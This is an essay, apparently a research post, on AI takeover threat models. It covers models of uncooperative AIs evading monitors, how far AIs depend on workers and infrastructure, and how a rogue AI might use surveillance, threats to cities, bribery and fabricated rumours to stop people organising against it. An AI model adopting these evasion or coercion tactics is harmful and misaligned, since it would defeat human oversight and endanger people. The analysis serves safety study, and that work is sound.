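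In Sahoo's main scenario, institutions reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years. Under other assumptions, they take between 8 and 50 years. The equation for capacity multiplies each year's capacity by a number no greater than 1, so capacity can stay level or fall but never grow. This makes it unsurprising that a threshold appears in every scenario, although Sahoo takes confidence from that result. The loss rates, 8% a year from delegation and 9% from disuse, come from research on subjects such as outsourcing and privatisation. Together they would halve an institution's capacity in a little under four years if it delegated everything. The rates are useful as rough guesses about the speed of decline, but they are little help in judging whether people could reverse it.

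### Keeping control while AI builds AI

In *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), the research group EleutherAI models whether AIs that build their own successors would keep cooperating with human oversight. The model divides the AIs' work into two pools. Uncooperative work escapes or undermines oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same. Cooperative work helps people find and fix such behaviour, but some of it accidentally adds to the uncooperative pool. EleutherAI calls this leakage.

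The central estimates start from published tests of current models, in which about 2.5% of behaviour is uncooperative. EleutherAI assumes that monitors catch only half of the uncooperative behaviour, so it puts the true figure at about 5%. It sets leakage at about 6% and assumes that uncooperative work reproduces itself as well as cooperative work does. It also assumes that uncooperative work is twice as effective at evading monitors as the same amount of cooperative work is at improving them. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so if AI labour grows faster, the same changes happen in fewer months.

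On the model's central path, the uncooperative share passes 10% when AIs contribute ten times as much as people to AI development, about 1.4 years after the two contributions are equal. It eventually settles at around 25%. EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats 10% as the start of high risk. When it ran the model with many other plausible values, the share stayed below 10% in only 35% of cases.

There is no single moment in the model when people hand over control. EleutherAI expected AI labour to match human labour about a year after the model's starting point, but nothing special happens then. AI labour may already match human labour at OpenAI, where agents do more days of work than the human researchers, although days of work are a cruder measure than the model's. Starting with fewer uncooperative AIs makes no lasting difference on the central path, because their share drifts to the same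 level. People would therefore have to keep monitoring throughout, and could not rely on having built one trustworthy generation of AIs.

Tripling the investment in monitoring would keep the uncooperative share below 10%, as would fixing known problems about six times as fast. Worse leakage steeply increases the effort needed. EleutherAI raised leakage to 90% to try to represent *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a new AI system suddenly turns out to be misaligned. Even thirty times as much progress on both monitoring and fixing then left the uncooperative share slightly above 10%.

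These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The companion post *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* reports that a rise of only 3 to 4% in how well uncooperative work reproduces itself would lead to a full takeover, and the model's creator puts little weight on the outputs as predictions. The model treats all misbehaviour as if it could spread to later systems, although almost none does today. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. The model also assumes that uncooperative AIs hide but never attack the cooperative ones. That is reasonable while they are few, but it makes the model least reliable when a point of no return would be most likely.

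### Signs that people could see in time

The most obvious sign is the rate at which developers catch their AIs misbehaving. In EleutherAI's simulations, if that rate is no higher than today's when AI labour equals human labour, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60%. If it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. When AI labour is five times human labour, the chance is 79% if the rate is no higher than today's and 22% if it is. A sudden wave of uncooperative AIs would probably be visible, because they would have to operate for a while before they could develop better ways to hide. Gradual change is harder to spot. For every simulated path that ends well, there is one that ends badly with almost the same record of observed misbehaviour, so a clean record would never prove that the AIs were safe.

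Developers could learn more by testing old models again with new methods. Anthropic's published results already show that newer audits tend to find more misbehaviour in the same models. Once new methods stopped finding more, developers would know roughly how much the original tests had missed, and could use that to judge their current tests. They would have to preserve the old models and the settings in which people used them. They would also get the answers late, which matters if AI is improving quickly.

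Everyday performance is a poor guide to human capacity. In Battu's model, people do familiar work faster with AI while losing the ability to handle anything new. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), another model of skill loss, finds that as AI improves, its help looks beneficial for longer, even as more starting points lead to lasting skill loss. A better test would be to periodically take the AI away and give people an unfamiliar problem.

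Sahoo suggests watching institutions for several other signs, such as shorter careers among experts in prevention, a declining ability to coordinate without AI, and officials challenging AI recommendations less often. The last sign is ambiguous, because officials might have less to object to. Checking a sample of the unchallenged recommendations would help tell the difference, as long as the institution still employed people who could judge them.

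Some changes might give very little warning. In simulations by Park and colleagues, human capability stays above 80% until AI is about 80% as capable as human experts. It falls to 59% when AI reaches 85%, and to 16% when AI reaches 90%. They use exam and coding scores to place GPT-4 just past the critical level in March 2023. Such scores probably overstate how well GPT-4 could replace a doctor or a lawyer, but even better measures might not show whether we have passed that level.

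A warning sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. In the invented example, a warning after two years would come too late for a year-long response, even though people still had more capacity than they needed. The companion post to EleutherAI's model proposes three zones to deal with this problem. In the green zone, uncooperative AIs are rare and the measurements are sound. The orange zone is a buffer where the measurements still work and people have time to get back to green. In the red zone, either the risk of takeover is too high or uncooperative AIs may be corrupting the measurements, in which case the warning system might wrongly show that everything is fine.

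## How much of the physical economy would an AI need to control?

How long people have to act depends partly on what the AI still needs from them. An AI might run for a month on one data centre and a store of fuel. To run for ten years, it would need someone to repair the data centre. To keep growing after that, it would need factories, mines and people or robots to work in them.

### What keeps AI running

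Large AI models run on thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so they have to shut down within minutes if the cooling fails. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, even ordinary midday heat made the training speed vary by 1 to 2% over the day, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

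Hardware often fails in a cluster of that size. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, 78% of them from hardware failures. Software can find a faulty server and move its work elsewhere, but someone still has to fix the server. *ReviveMoE* (2026) notes that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, and that many of those failures needed a repair by the vendor. Network equipment is more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches at Alibaba failed each month. At that rate, a cluster with 16,000 such links would lose about nine a month.

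The technicians who do these repairs are a small part of the workforce that AI relies on. Other people run power stations, climb poles to replace fibre-optic cables and deliver spare parts. New chips come from some of the most complicated factories in the world, which etch circuits into silicon wafers. The wafers start as very pure quartz from a few specialised mines.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a self-sufficient AI population as the milestone at which AI would need none of these people. This is a set of AI systems, and the chips, power plants, factories and robots supporting them, that could keep making more copies of itself "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Cotra thought one might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

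Whether AIs count as self-sufficient depends on what people have built as well as on what AI could do in principle. If AI systems could run a power station but a company still employed people to do it, the AIs would not yet be self-sufficient. Cotra expects any such delay to last at most a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work.

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages by which an industry might get there. It reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce anything at all without people, *parity* when removing the AIs would slow production more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would speed production up. No major industry has reached even adequacy. For example, farms would harvest nothing if people could not work on them.

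Human workers lose leverage as an industry passes these milestones. Until the whole chain that produces and powers AI reaches adequacy, the AIs would eventually stop running if all humans stopped working. Between adequacy and parity, a total strike would still slow the AIs badly, which might give people time to try something else. After supremacy, a total strike would help the AIs.

### The debate over robots

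Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written for years about self-driving cars and robots, thinks self-sufficient AI will take much longer to arrive than Cotra forecasts. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee argues that machines in the physical world nearly always take longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. Their maker has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that repairs and human support used up the profits. For a robot as capable as a person, he expects it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or more affordable machines.

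He has two main doubts about today's humanoid robots. Their hands have far less sense of touch than human ones, so it is hard for them to pick something up without crushing it. The robots also wear out, and one that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is little use. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut.

Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing machines much more useful. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a recent result that supports her view. Figure, a Californian robot maker, reported that its humanoids completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Better training data thus made a large difference, but the robots still failed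 nearly half the time, which is too often for most people to employ them as cleaners.

Evidence from factories supports Lee. *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米* (古月, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Caijing, reports that dexterous robot hands last only a few weeks to two or three months in continuous industrial use. One manufacturer's robots produced 50 to 70% as much per hour as a person. Small errors also add up, since a robot that gets each movement right 99% of the time will complete ten in a row only about 90% of the time. Wang Xingxing, who founded the robot maker Unitree, blames the AI models' poor understanding of touch and contact, and expects a solution within one to three years. A solution would remove Cotra's bottleneck, but the hands would still break.

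### What chip workers know

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

Cotra answers that companies would have good commercial reasons to train AI on this knowledge before anyone disappeared, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Lee questions how strong the commercial reasons are, since replacing the workers would save their salaries without necessarily making the machines run faster. Cotra replies that chip makers already can't expand fast enough to meet demand.

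Unwritten knowledge is a better defence against a sudden takeover than a slow one. An AI that seized a chip factory tomorrow might be unable to run it. But if it first spent ten years helping the engineers, who would probably welcome the help, it could learn most of what they know.

It is hard to tell how far automation has gone. Lee guesses that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people mainly to deal with problems. Cotra wants someone to find out how much of its work TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, has automated, but there seems to be no public figure. Even a good figure for TSMC would leave out its suppliers, and their suppliers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests one way to include them. It uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own machines.

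An AI might do without robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades, since engineers who can build airliners still can't build anything like a bird. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) also questions Cotra's suggestion that superhuman AIs could develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two.

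### How many robots there are

Robot makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counts for the first half of the year differ widely. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted about 22,000, and the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). A Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

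Most of these robots entertain, teach, guide visitors or collect data. On Counterpoint's figures, 13% of the first-half shipments went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in all. Price is one reason so few work in factories and warehouses. In *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, Black (2026) calculates from the filings of Agility, an American company, that its early customers will pay $100,000 a year for each robot. At that price, many employers would do better with a simple machine and a person to load it, and Lee expects that arrangement to last for a long time.

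Production of humanoid robots could grow quickly if the robots became useful. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) found that the tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supplies are enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the expansion and that robots don't help to build robots, so an AI might expand production faster.

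If output reached 10 million a year by then and kept doubling annually, the total would pass 100 million around the end of 2033. That is sooner than Lee expects, but the calculation leaves out wear. If a robot's hands lasted two months, 20 million working robots would need 120 million new pairs a year.

### Why the number of helpers matters

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Nobody has counted them. Cotra would like someone to track the number over time, because an AI could become dangerous long before the number reached zero.

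If an AI needed 30 million workers and paid each of them $30,000 a year, its wage bill would be $900 billion, and it would depend on the cooperation of a workforce the size of a large country's. If it needed only 3,000, it could pay each of them $1 million a year for $3 billion in total. It could also threaten their families, or look for 3,000 people who wanted it to win. Almost everyone else could then refuse to work for it without affecting it.

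Cotra thinks millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of people to help them. Lee doubts it, because the leftover jobs are so spread out. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Lee thinks AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. But he expects that such a society would need tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse.

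Workers might not know they were helping a rogue AI, and so might see no reason to refuse. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, pointed out that Amazon warehouse workers already pack and ship items on a computer's instructions. If a rogue AI took over the computer, the work would look the same. But Lee, like Carlsmith, thinks an AI would struggle to hide large projects. Building a big factory in a developed country usually requires a permit, local officials want to meet whoever is in charge, and workers making weapons would become suspicious. So people might unknowingly keep an AI running for a long time, but they would be more likely to notice if it asked them to build an army.

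Another reader suggested deliberately keeping AI dependent on humans by banning robots with human-level dexterity. Inspectors could recognise a dexterous robot more easily than a hidden internet connection. But the ban would be very expensive and would have to cover every country, since any country that ignored it would gain an economic advantage.

### How long the chips would last

If people stopped making new chips, existing AI systems would lose computing power only as their hardware failed. About 9% of GPUs fail in a year, according to the computer scientist David Bader in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). At that rate, the share still working after five years would be

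$$0.91^5 \approx 0.62, \quad \text{or } 62\%.$$

Meta's data give a similar rate. Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, and GPU problems caused 58.7% of them. That is about 246 problems among 16,000 GPUs, or roughly 10% a year. But an interruption is not always a permanent failure, and some of those GPUs probably worked again after a restart.

The newer job on 32,000 GPUs suggests a lower rate. If each server held eight GPUs, as is common, faults in the processors and their memory affected about 3% of GPUs a year. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, collects anecdotes that also suggest a lower rate, including a university cluster that reportedly lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years. But GPUs in the Titan supercomputer lasted only about 2.8 years on average. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses that figure to derive a failure rate of about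 30% a year.

| Failures per year | Working after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 74% |
| 9% | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% |

Better software could make up for much of the computing capacity lost as chips fail. Cotra expects that AIs would first multiply by making their own code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. If 9% of chips failed each year, a 10% annual gain in efficiency would keep the number of copies steady.

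A lack of repairs would do damage sooner than a lack of new chips. If IBM's failure rates applied and each failure permanently disabled a machine, 54% to 78% of the machines would still work after one year, and 5% to 30% after five. An AI with a few robots or loyal technicians could slow the decline by reusing parts from failed machines.

A data centre that loses power stops at once unless it has batteries or generators, and generators run only until their fuel runs out. The times below are rough estimates for an AI that has made no special preparations.

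| What people withhold | When the AI loses substantial computing power |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Immediately, or within days if there are generators |
| Cooling | Minutes to hours |
| Network links | Each site keeps running, but loses contact with the others |
| Repairs and spare parts | Months |
| New chips | Years |
| Quartz and other raw materials | Years, after existing stocks run out |

People who need results within days have to control electricity, cooling or networks. Controlling chip factories and mines helps only if they can already contain the AI for years. A chip embargo could still stop an AI from growing, which matters a great deal if the AI is not yet strong enough to win.

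### Could a few robots rebuild everything?

An AI could prepare for a power cut by getting its own supply. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines an extreme case in which everyone on Earth has died, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it operates remotely. The robots can build more robots from scrap, and whenever they find another chip and solar panel, the AI can run another copy of itself.

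A commenter argued that robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry. The commenter expected the power grid to collapse within days, and thought AIs that had not already automated the economy might need at least 300 to 3,000 years to restart robot production. Byrnes replied that solar cells can work for 30 years without a grid, that chips can last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and clean, and that one robot can repair another. He argued that the AI would therefore have plenty of time to learn to make chips. It could use electron-beam machines, which are slow but much simpler than the machines in today's factories, and build millions of them to compensate.

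The commenter then conceded that an AI independent of the grid could rebuild, though painfully and slowly. The commenter had been thinking of an AI that needed large data centres, while Byrnes had assumed that each copy needed about one chip.

There are plenty of chips to scavenge. Fortune (2025) describes plans to use idle chips in homes, offices and games consoles for AI, although they can be slower than a proper cluster. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that the most powerful chips are harder to reuse because they need a data centre's power, cooling, networking and expertise. It is also uncertain whether scavenged chips would last long enough. Half would still work after 23 years if 3% failed each year, but after only a little over seven years if 9% did.

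The robots are a more serious problem. Their number grows only if each one builds more than one replacement before it breaks down for good, and industrial robot hands currently last a few months at most. Byrnes would start with cruder robots. He notes that students have built fingerless robots for $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal, and that good engineers can make decent hands from ordinary parts.

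His scenario also leaves out the people who might interfere. Survivors could easily smash two robots collecting solar panels, so the argument doesn't show that a small AI could defeat a surviving group of people. But it suggests that people who defeated a large AI wouldn't be safe if they left a small one alone. Byrnes expects a superintelligent AI to begin by hiring, bribing, threatening and tricking people. The commenter thought such an AI would be more likely to succeed by waiting while people automated their own jobs.

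### People need the same infrastructure

The power stations that supply data centres also supply hospitals and water pumps, and the fibre-optic cables that connect AIs also carry payments and emergency calls. An AI could therefore threaten people without controlling the whole grid. If it could cut power to one large city in winter, the government might decide not to shut down its data centres.

In such a standoff, much depends on which side can last longer. Suppose an AI's data centre has fuel for a week and the hospitals nearby have fuel for two days. If both lose power, people will be under pressure to give in first. If the hospitals had fuel for a month, the same power cut would favour the people. Hand pumps and stocks of fuel and food could therefore help a resistance as much as weapons could.

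The AI's threats also have limits. If it relies on tens of millions of workers, it also relies on the farms, water and medicine that keep them alive, so it can't let the economy collapse without harming itself. Cotra points out that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. But rulers have always depended on farmers, and farmers have rarely gained power as a result. Cotra thinks AIs might take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work.

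The protection is also uneven, because an AI could punish a city whose people did nothing it needed and still treat chip engineers and power workers well. The fewer workers it needed, the more cities it could threaten without risking the work it depended on.

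## How much surveillance would it take to stop people organising?

Workers who could stop an AI by refusing to work for it would first have to agree to refuse, and the AI might overhear them. To prevent such an agreement, the AI would have to collect information about people, identify the organisers and act before many others joined. Governments have long known how to collect information on a large scale, but have found it harder to employ enough people to interpret it and follow it up.

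### From listening to acting

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, ran one of the densest surveillance networks in history. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 staff and 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.5% and 0.84% of the population, according to Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Stasi officers chose nearly all of them, met them regularly in secret and interpreted their reports, so every stage took people's time.

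China has automated some of this work. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, describes the Golden Shield Project, a police system that scans identity cards at hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices and checks them against a list of people the police consider a threat. If someone on the list books a train to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. Software identifies the traveller, but the police still need officers to intervene. The system can also attack websites and insert fabricated posts into online discussions without any officers on the street.

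A rogue AI that controlled the right systems could go further and cancel the ticket, freeze the traveller's bank account or send the traveller's friends a false message calling off the meeting. It would still need guards or robots to keep anyone in a cell.

Automation may help a ruler most by reading people's messages. Suppose 100 million people each write 2,000 words of messages a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading all the messages would take almost 1.7 million full-time readers. If software could read a million words for ten cents, reading them all would cost $20,000 a day.

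Early detection is very useful to a ruler because it can help them stop a protest from happening. The political scientist Minxin Pei, in an interview with Cheung (2024), calls this "preventive repression". He considers it much less damaging to a ruler than cracking down after a protest, as China did at Tiananmen in 1989.

### Does surveillance reduce protest?

Governments buy more surveillance equipment where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places could make surveillance appear to cause protests. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used weather to avoid this problem. They collected news records of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, and searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI. They then identified which local weather made unrest more likely when there was already unrest elsewhere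 in the country, and checked whether that weather had less effect where the police had bought more AI.

An increase of one standard deviation in police AI, roughly the typical difference between areas, cut the effect of the weather on protests by a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone made no difference, which suggests that the police already had enough pictures but lacked ways to identify the people in them. Facial-recognition AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

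Although the weather was random, the AI purchases were not, so other features of the areas that bought AI could explain part of the result. Even the larger effect removed only half of the weather's influence, so these systems made local unrest less common but did not end it.

Xu compared changes across about 3,000 Chinese counties, between those that had completed parts of the Golden Shield and those that had not. After the first phase, spending on police and courts rose by between 3.6% and 11.6% relative to other counties, depending on the statistical method. The second phase added street cameras, and arrests of political activists nearly doubled relative to the average. Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system. Xu's explanation is that rulers have to keep everyone fairly content when they can't tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens, but surveillance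 lets them identify the opponents and arrest only them. An AI with good surveillance would likewise have less reason to treat the general population well.

Xu's spending figures stop in 2007, before facial recognition was widespread. Better information seems to have given the police more to do then. Beraja and colleagues studied later years and found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This fits the idea that automation first creates work for staff and later replaces some of it, though the two studies measured different things.

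Arrests can also be a misleading measure of repression. Steinert (2022) found in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment* that East German counties with more spies for each person under observation imprisoned fewer people for political reasons between 1984 and 1988. Steinert argues that better information helped the Stasi rule out false suspects. The Stasi also used more of what it called decomposition, in which agents secretly harassed people, for example by spreading half-true stories that ruined their reputations and friendships. Language models would be well suited to writing such stories, so an AI might break up a resistance group by making its members suspect each other, without arresting anyone.

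### Blocking the call to assemble

People who want to act together have to tell one another when and where. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors reached them, and later checked which had disappeared. The censors were removing posts that might bring people together to act, while posts that savagely criticised the government were no more likely to be removed than others.

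The same researchers then ran an experiment, described in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014). They wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 sites. Some were about real protests, such as one by villagers whose land officials had taken for a golf course, and others were about ordinary policies. Censors were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to remove the posts about events involving collective action, whether the posts supported the government or opposed it. *Dilemma of Criticism* notes that other researchers think censors instead target news that threatens the regime's legitimacy.

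Software did little of the useful censoring. Two-thirds of the sites automatically held back some posts based on keywords, but this caught slightly more posts that praised the government than posts that attacked it. Human censors corrected the mistakes, usually within about a day. To learn how the sites did this, King and colleagues set up their own social media site and asked their software supplier for advice. The supplier recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, they estimated that Chinese internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

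Language models can judge what a post means, which removes much of the need for human readers. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that even GPT-3, a model from 2020, could learn to classify text from a few examples, and that governments could use this to identify dissent. It also mentions reports of people using language models to translate protest announcements and target dissidents abroad. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance. Neither the reports nor the general claim about costs shows how many organisers such a system would catch, so they are weaker evidence than the studies of protests and arrests, but they do suggest that a shortage of human readers will no longer protect people.

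An AI that copied China's approach might let people complain about it freely. The complaints would help it find out who was unhappy and why. People might take this freedom as a sign that nobody was watching, and learn that they were wrong only when they tried to arrange a meeting.

### How long could a group stay hidden?

Suppose each member of a secret group has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of exposing it, perhaps by talking to the wrong person or forgetting to switch off a phone. If these risks are independent, the chance that $n$ people stay hidden for $m$ months is

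$$(1-0.001)^{nm}.$$

Ten people would have an 89% chance ($0.999^{120}$) of staying hidden for a year. For 58 people, the chance would be about 50%, and for a thousand, about six in a million.

Acting quickly would help a lot, because the thousand people would have a 79% chance of staying hidden for a week. They could also split into 100 cells of ten that knew nothing about one another. The AI would then expose an average of about 11 cells in a year. But cells with no contact couldn't agree on when to act. They might decide in advance to respond to some public signal, such as the first large blackout of the winter, though an AI could anticipate that. Xu notes that the Chinese government already steps up preventive repression before events that could serve as a signal for protest.

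Informers make recruitment especially dangerous. If 0.84% of people were informers, as in East Germany, a group of ten recruited at random would have a 92% chance of including no informer, but a group of a thousand would have only about a 0.02% chance. Real groups reduce the risk by recruiting people they trust, but the Stasi sent informers towards groups it suspected. Lichter and colleagues quote a historian's judgement that the Stasi's presence prevented independent discussion "in all but the smallest groups".

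### The problem of false alarms

Now suppose an AI watches 100 million people, of whom 10,000 are organisers. Its detector catches 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,900 organisers and 99,990 other people, so the share of flagged people who really were organisers would be

$$\frac{9{,}900}{9{,}900 + 99{,}990} \approx 9\%.$$

A human police force would struggle to follow everyone on the list. If following one suspect around the clock took ten officers, the force would need 1.1 million, or about 1.1% of the population. That is more than twice the share of East Germans who worked full-time for the Stasi, and most of the officers would be following innocent people.

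An AI could then check each flagged person again by reading their old messages. If this second check caught 99% of the organisers on the list and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 9,800 organisers and 1,000 innocent people would remain, and the list would be 91% correct. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and a system that mistook a joke for a plot once might well do so again.

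The AI might also not narrow down the first list at all. Steinert distinguishes rulers who want to save resources, and so punish only confirmed opponents, from rulers who want total control and would rather punish innocent people than miss a dissident. An AI of the second kind could disconnect all 110,000 people on the list, who are only 0.11% of the population. That would anger their families and friends, and if many of the 110,000 did work the AI needed, it would lose that work.

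### Where people could still hide

An AI can only hear what a device or an informer picks up. People can leave their phones at home and talk on a walk, or pass notes. This is slow, and leaving a phone at home looks suspicious if few other people do it. The Stasi used informers to monitor private conversations. An AI could recruit its own by paying or threatening people, but it would then depend on people who might lie to it.

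Surveillance by machine may also do less harm to the trust that such meetings require. Lichter and colleagues found that people from East German counties with more Stasi informers trusted strangers less even in the 2000s, long after the Stasi had gone. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, surveyed over 500 Chinese students and found that both digital and in-person surveillance discouraged them from taking part in civic life, but digital surveillance was less likely to make them distrust one another. So people watched mainly by cameras might still be willing to confide in their neighbours.

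Coverage is also uneven. The camera programme that Xu studied had reached about 660 counties by 2012, and city cameras reveal little about what happens on farms. Organisers could more easily hide and plan in remote places, but to take counter-action they would eventually have to reach power stations, data centres or the people who work there, and an AI would probably have the most sensors at those sites.

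People could also feed the AI false information. If a million ordinary people in the earlier example began using organisers' phrases and visiting their meeting places, the detector would flag nearly all of them, and only 0.9% of the people it flagged would be real organisers. Finding a million people willing to look suspicious is hard, but they wouldn't need to know any secrets, and software could invent some of them.

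The last limit comes from fear. Steinert notes that the harder a ruler tries to find and punish dissent, the more reason people have to conceal it, so the ruler can't tell whether a calm population is loyal or frightened. In Xu's data, the gap in arrests between counties with and without the new cameras had closed by 2017. This may be because the police had already arrested most of the activists or because people had learned to hide, but the data can't show which. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that people in China become less compliant again as they get used to surveillance and reconsider how likely punishment is. To keep people afraid, an AI would have to keep punishing some of them, and the rest would learn something from each punishment about what the AI could see.

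### How complete would surveillance have to be?

Rearranging the formula for hidden groups gives the level of surveillance an AI would need to leave a group only a 1% chance of lasting a year.

| Members | Monthly chance that each member exposes the group |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12% |
| 10 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 0.038% |

An AI could break up a secret organisation of a thousand people even if it missed almost everything they did, as long as each member made a noticeable mistake about once in 200 years. To break up a group of three careful friends, it would need each of them to give the group away about once every eight months, which would probably require microphones in most homes or an informer in most families. No government studied here came close to that level of surveillance.

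But an AI may not need to watch every group of three. Most of them can't do it much harm, and the dangerous ones include someone with access to a power station, a network hub or a data centre. Watching a few thousand such people very closely would be far easier than watching 100 million, and an AI could also bar those few thousand from the sites.

Mass movements are too large to stay secret, so they depend on growing faster than the AI can respond. An AI that could monitor most phones and public places, and block messages within minutes, could probably stop a movement that needed months of central planning. It would be less likely to stop a sudden protest with no organisers. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's dissidents, and the regime still fell after the protests of 1989. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, found that people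 mobilised earlier in counties where more people had been imprisoned for political reasons, even after allowing for how much opposition the Stasi had recorded there. An AI might do better than the Stasi at keeping a crowd from forming, because it could use software to block a city's phones in an afternoon. But once several hundred thousand people were in the streets, identifying them would be of little use to an AI that had no way to disperse them.

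## Could enough people act together?

Even if an AI never arrested an organiser or blocked a message, people who all wanted it gone might still do nothing. Striking or marching alone is dangerous and achieves little, so most people wait until they see others doing it, and no protest starts if everyone waits.

### Why a willing crowd may not act

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes each person by a *threshold*, the number of others who have to act before that person will join in. Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

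If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends after the instigator breaks the window, because nobody is willing to be the second rioter. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

An AI trying to prevent a strike might therefore only need to remove or frighten the few people who would join second or third, if it could identify them through surveillance. But a small change can also restart a movement. If one more instigator joined the crowd with the gap, two people would act at once, both people with threshold 2 would follow, and everyone else would join in turn.

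Granovetter finds the same thing in a less artificial crowd of 100 people, whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If their thresholds are fairly similar, no more than about six people riot. Once the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. An opinion poll that reported only the average would not show this difference.

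Whether a crowd riots also depends on chance. If each crowd is a random sample of 100 people from a city where thresholds are spread evenly, there is a 37% chance that it contains no instigator and a 14% chance that it contains one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. Just over half of these crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter. Repeated attempts improve the odds. If ten independent gatherings each have a 10% chance of growing large, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

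### Hidden opposition

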